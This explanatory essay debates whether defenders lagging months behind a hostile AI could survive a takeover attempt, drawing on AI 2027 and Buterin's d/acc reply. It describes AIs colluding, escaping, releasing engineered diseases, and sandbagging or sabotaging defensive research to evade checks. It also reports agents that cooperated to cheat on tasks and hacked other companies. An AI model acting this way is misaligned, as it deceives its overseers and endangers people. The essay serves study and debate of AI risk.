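Luck also affects how fast a worm spreads, especially at the start. Moore, Shannon and colleagues ran 100 simulations of a worm like Code Red, which picks its targets at random. After four hours, it had infected 55% of vulnerable machines on average, but in the worst 5% of runs it had infected at least 80%. They recommend against designing for the average outbreak, since a defense that is just good enough for that will often fail.

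The formula also assumes that growth never slows. If an outbreak would end on its own at 800,000 cases, it would never reach a ruinous level of 1,000,000, and the defender could survive any lag, but the formula still gives a limit of 40 days. An accurate forecast needs to include how the spread slows as people become immune or change their behavior.

The hardest number to estimate is usually *K*. Nobody knows how many absent workers it would take to shut down a power grid, or how many lost trucks would make an army stop fighting. When losses are steady, a small mistake in *K* can matter a lot. If the army needs 800 trucks instead of 600, it has 10 days instead of 20.

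Uncertainty about *K* matters less when harm spreads, because a tenfold error changes the longest survivable lag by only about ten days if cases double every three days. The doubling time, *T*, can matter more. If *K* could be anywhere from 100,000 to 10 million and *T* anywhere from 2.2 to 4.3 days, the longest survivable lag could be anywhere from 22 to 71 days. A government whose best guess is 40 days should therefore make sure it can respond in about three weeks.

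## Would a lead of a few months let a hostile AI win?

Some forecasters think that defenders only six months behind an AI that set out to take over the world would be too late to stop it. The debate over this claim grew out of AI 2027, a detailed fictional forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025.

In the story, an American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. By December 2027 it has a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at every mental task. There are signs that the AI has goals of its own, but a Chinese company is only two or three months behind, so OpenBrain keeps racing. Both countries' AIs turn out to be hostile. They secretly make a deal and merge into a successor called Consensus-1, while people and robots build the factories it needs. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen quietly spreading diseases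 in major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray, and hunts the survivors with drones. (In a second ending, OpenBrain slows down and humanity survives.)

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied in *My response to AI 2027* (July 2025). He accepts the scenario's superhuman AI for the sake of argument but objects that only the attacker seems to benefit from it. In AI 2027, medicine has cured cancer and aging by 2029. Buterin thinks a world that can do that should also have much better defenses than ours, so biological attack, hacking and mass persuasion would each be far from certain to succeed.

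### What Buterin would build

Buterin had been arguing for such defenses since *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wants to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, an approach he calls *defensive acceleration*, or d/acc. He also favors defenses that don't depend on one government or company, because whoever runs a central defense could misuse it.

Buterin's follow-up essay, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), imagines a pandemic in 2042 that could have been five times as bad as COVID-19. Most buildings already filter their air, and people carry pocket devices that detect the virus in a room. About 60% of people put on a mask when the device beeps and stay home when they test positive, and the disease is gone two months later.

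The reply to AI 2027 roughly estimates that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, that telling people at once that they are infected could cut it by a factor of 3, and that strengthening the immune defenses of the airways could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would cut transmission by a factor of 18. That would stop even measles from spreading, since a person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others when nobody is immune.

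The estimate depends on nearly everyone having the equipment. If a fifth of infections happen in homes and buses without filters, better air cuts transmission by a factor of 2.5 instead of 4, and the total reduction falls to a factor of about 11. That would still easily stop the original strain of COVID-19, but it wouldn't stop measles.

For software, Buterin expects defenders to win in the end, because developers with strong AI could find the serious bugs before they release a program. He cites a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, but this is thin evidence because it comes from an AI-generated survey. He also argues that if the 100 million superintelligent copies in AI 2027 can't write secure code, they can't be as powerful as described. But in that scenario the copies work for the attacker, and Buterin accepts that a bug finder available only to attackers would find plenty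 of bugs in the short term.

Buterin's defense against persuasion is for everyone to have an AI on their own device that is loyal to them and warns them of manipulation. A Taiwanese app called Message Checker already does a modest version of this by scanning messages on people's phones. If there isn't time to equip everyone, Buterin would start with the politicians, officials and programmers who make the important decisions.

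These defenses work only if local authorities that the hostile AI doesn't control run physical security, the AI can't hack all their defenses at once, and it doesn't persuade people that defending themselves is pointless. Even then, Buterin doesn't promise a clean human victory, but he hopes that a good chance of partially failing would deter the AI from attacking.

### Six months or three?

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that careful preparation could defeat any particular attack, and that a friendly AI could prepare quickly enough. But a more capable AI could think of an attack the defenders had missed, or sabotage their preparations, so Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lead is probably too large to defend against. The situation would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the front and at least one had a trustworthy AI. But Kokotajlo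 expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months, putting the careful companies outside that range.

Stopping the first strike might not be enough either. Kokotajlo points out that France could protect its power grid and networks from hacking and still face an army of robots built by the combined economies of the United States and China.

The AI researcher Tom Davidson replied that a six-month delay seems fine, because both a takeover and the defenses against it would take years of physical construction. The scenario's timeline supports this, with about 30 months between superintelligence and the attack. A trustworthy AI six months behind would have 24 months to prepare, and one three months behind would have 27, so it hardly matters whether the delay is three months or six.

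The lead matters much more if the attack needs less preparation. If a hostile AI could be ready in nine months, one defender would have three months and the other six. That might be long enough to fix the most important software, but not to put filters in most of the world's buildings.

Davidson's argument also depends on the attacker having about as much to build as the defender. An AI might need only one well-equipped laboratory to make a disease. Consensus-1 waits until 2030 largely so that it has enough robots to replace human workers and is nearly certain to win. Defenders get two years because the AI depends on people and is cautious, and a less patient AI might leave them less time.

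Buterin explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, why the size of a lead is hard to judge. If every AI's power doubles at a constant rate, a follower six months behind always has the same fraction of the leader's power, but if the doublings keep getting faster, that fraction shrinks.

Suppose an AI's power is inversely proportional to the months it has left before a final breakthrough. When the leader has 24 months left, a follower six months behind has 30, so the leader is 1.25 times as powerful. With six months left, the leader is twice as powerful, and with one month left, seven times as powerful. Buterin's worst case is a single sudden discovery, such as one that multiplies computing power by 100, which would let whoever made it first make all the other discoveries before anyone else.

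AI 2027 describes fast growth in research and slower growth in industry. In September 2027, its AI makes a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week, so a six-month lead at that rate would be worth 26 years of earlier research. But its robot economy takes roughly a year to double, so a six-month lead would mean only about 41% more robots. Kokotajlo's worry is most convincing if better ideas can quickly make up for a shortage of equipment. If they can't, Davidson's confidence is more convincing.

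A pause in AI development would help defenders, who could keep installing equipment while the leader's research stopped. If liability laws weren't enough, Buterin would want governments to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all approved them every week. This system would have to be in place before a hostile AI won its overseers' trust, and Buterin worries that armed forces would demand an exemption.

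### Whether the rivals are trustworthy

A company close behind the leader doesn't help defenders if its AI is hostile too. In AI 2027, the Chinese company is within three months of OpenBrain, and its AI joins the attack.

The AI safety researcher Abram Demski thinks Buterin's plan needs many more independent powers than AI 2027 has. He doubts that adding companies would help, because the companies would all train their AIs with similar methods and data. If each of three companies has an independent 30% chance of making a trustworthy AI, there is a 66% chance that at least one succeeds. But if their similar training means they all succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 30% however many companies there are.

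Lukas Finnveden expects several hostile superintelligences could work together to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Davidson asked why they wouldn't make deals with people instead. A single defector could expose all the others. Humans can also offer contracts backed by courts, while AIs plotting to break the law have less reason to trust each other. Finnveden supports offering such deals, but thinks humans probably wouldn't offer a large share of future resources even if that would prevent a takeover. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, argued that people couldn't enforce a deal with a superintelligence or check that it was genuine.

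Davidson conceded that superintelligent AIs would eventually become good at making useful deals, while humans might not. But an AI with modest goals might settle for a small payment, and only a few people would have to agree to it. Whether such a deal would work depends on the AI's goals, which nobody can know in advance.

Kokotajlo had challenged Buterin and Davidson to write scenarios in which humans keep control. His group, the AI Futures Project, published a scenario close to that, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). In it, three American companies start 2027 only a month apart, and one of the two trailing companies develops a trustworthy AI. The government makes the leader sell most of its computing power to that company. The hostile AIs escape and gain influence in other countries, but they put their chance of a takeover at only 10% and settle for a deal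 in which humanity keeps the Earth and gives up three-quarters of space.

A story can't show that such an outcome is likely. Its author says the story includes the trustworthy AI partly because the author is more optimistic than the rest of the group about making one. Kokotajlo found the story a bit too fast and too optimistic, but takes it seriously because similar things often happen when the group acts out such crises. In the story, friendly AIs benefit from having the truth and most people on their side, while hostile AIs can break laws and attack wherever defense is hardest.

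A large lead could also protect people if the leader is trustworthy. Writing about the recent discoveries in cryptography, Mowshowitz (2026) warns in *AI #197* that some future AI discoveries could be terrifying, especially without the large lead that closed American models have. A hostile group that made such a discovery first would have no reason to warn anyone.

Buterin still doesn't want to rely on this. *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that his new essay criticizes "Plan C", in which a supposedly safe company seeks a decisive lead. *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he thinks the plan could make even safety-minded companies distrust each other, and that he prefers wider access to open-weight models and more defensive capacity in more places.

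It isn't clear that such a balance would last. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Being Against Handoverism* that the known alternatives to letting AIs take charge are either worse or "severely unstable", and that the only better plan is not to build superintelligence. Buterin and Kokotajlo would both slow its development, Buterin probably through a treaty on advanced hardware and Kokotajlo through international regulation. Their disagreement matters most if governments fail to slow it.

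### Defenses designed by the attacker

Demski objects that in AI 2027 all the defensive technology would come from AIs, and the best of them are on the same side. Those AIs could fail to invent whatever would stop them, or produce a poor version. A hostile AI asked to invent a better air filter might not want it to work, unlike the German engineers who built a radar to defeat chaff.

Davidson thinks people might notice if an AI held back good ideas for defense. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts draw up their own list. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had left out, the company would have reason to be suspicious and could train the AI not to hold back. Davidson doubts a company would go to this much trouble and isn't sure how much it would help.

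Kokotajlo compares the problem to judging OpenAI from outside. Many people want to stop AI companies from gaining unaccountable power, and experts could list ten reforms that OpenAI hasn't made. But reasonable people disagree about which reforms matter, so a missing one proves little. A hostile AI could likewise run many defensive projects for show and leave out the few that would stop it.

Finnveden answered that OpenBrain's staff would have much more influence over their AI than a few campaign groups have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo agreed that things would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI and wanted better defenses, but he had imagined that the leaders trusted it and a few junior employees were worried. Davidson's method therefore depends on the company staying suspicious of an AI that has been very useful.

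Some defenses are also easier to check than others. An engineer can test a filter, no matter who designed it, by blowing particles through it and counting how many get past, but nobody can run a similar test on an idea the AI never mentioned. Training an AI on the omissions that people catch might only teach it to hide them better.

The objection applies less to defenses that people put in place before AIs are capable of such sabotage. A hospital that installs ordinary filters now doesn't have to trust a superintelligence to design them, though it might still face a weapon the filters can't stop.

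### Weapons that don't hurt the user

Tabarrok argued that the balance was stable because attackers also have to defend themselves. O'Keefe suggests that an AI could avoid this need by using weapons that harm only living things, such as a poison that made the air unbreathable. People would need sealed shelters, and most would die. An AI that no longer needed human workers would lose very little. It might also keep its weapons secret or build ones that humans couldn't operate, so nobody could copy them.

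Britain held back its radar-jamming foil because Germany could have used it too. A government would have a far stronger reason to hold back mirror bacteria, because they could kill its own citizens and crops. An AI that ran on robots and solar power would not have that reason, because it would have no citizens or crops to lose.

The objection removes one source of defenses and one reason for restraint. But people threatened by a weapon would still want protection from it, and Buterin's filters don't depend on the attacker needing them too. The objection also makes a rival AI's motives more important, because that AI could survive a plague as easily as the attacker and would build people a defense only if it cared about them or needed them.

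Buterin admits that the case for biological defense doesn't cover mirror bacteria or mosquito-sized drones. The essay says it is easier to see how to defend against these, but gives no details. This seems doubtful for mirror bacteria, because filters in buildings can't protect crops or remove bacteria from the soil.

### Evidence so far

Several things that researchers could observe before anyone builds a superintelligence would help to settle the argument:

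| What to watch | Would favor Buterin and Davidson | Would favor Kokotajlo and Demski |
|---|---|---|
| The gap between leading companies as AI does more of their research | It stays the same or shrinks | It grows, or the leader takes over its rivals |
| The time from a new AI design to working factories | Years, even with AI managers | Months |
| The spread of filters and disease detectors | Most buildings in some large cities have them within a year or two | They remain pilot projects |
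| How AIs from different companies misbehave | In different ways, and they report each other | In similar ways, and they cover for each other |
| Tests in which an AI deliberately withholds a good idea | Weaker AIs and human experts usually notice | They notice only clumsy attempts |

The evidence on gaps between models slightly favors Buterin, because open-weight models have moved closer to the best closed ones at hacking since 2025. But this comparison covers only released models, and a company may have a much stronger one that it hasn't released. The evidence also comes from a period when AI did less of the research than it would in Kokotajlo's scenario.

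The most direct evidence about trustworthiness comes from OpenAI. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), an essay marking a year since the book of the same name, describes how AI agents at the company began to escape in May and soon reached the internet. Groups of agents worked together to cheat on tasks and gain resources, and in July they hacked other companies. OpenAI began to explain what had happened only at the end of July, and the public learned in August that the events were worse than the first announcements had implied.

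This supports the fear that AIs can cooperate against their instructions for weeks before outsiders find out. It is weaker evidence that AIs from rival companies would cooperate, since these agents all came from one company. People eventually discovered the agents, and a rival's AI, GLM-5.2, helped. Hugging Face used it to investigate a break-in that was apparently part of the same episode. That is a small example of the independent help Buterin wants, though it came after the attack, and these agents were far less capable than a superintelligence.

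The record on building defenses early is poor. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, asked in the discussion of Buterin's reply why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged. If defensive AI stays ahead by default, such a tool should have existed before the problem did. The example shows only that nobody had made the tool available in time, not that it is impossible to build.

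In *The d/acc Ecosystem*, Owocki (2026) supports Buterin's program but says it has a funding problem and that someone needs to find out which projects reduce harm. Inventing many of the filters and detectors in Buterin's plan doesn't require a superintelligence. The number of buildings that have them when one arrives will depend partly on how much people spend before then.
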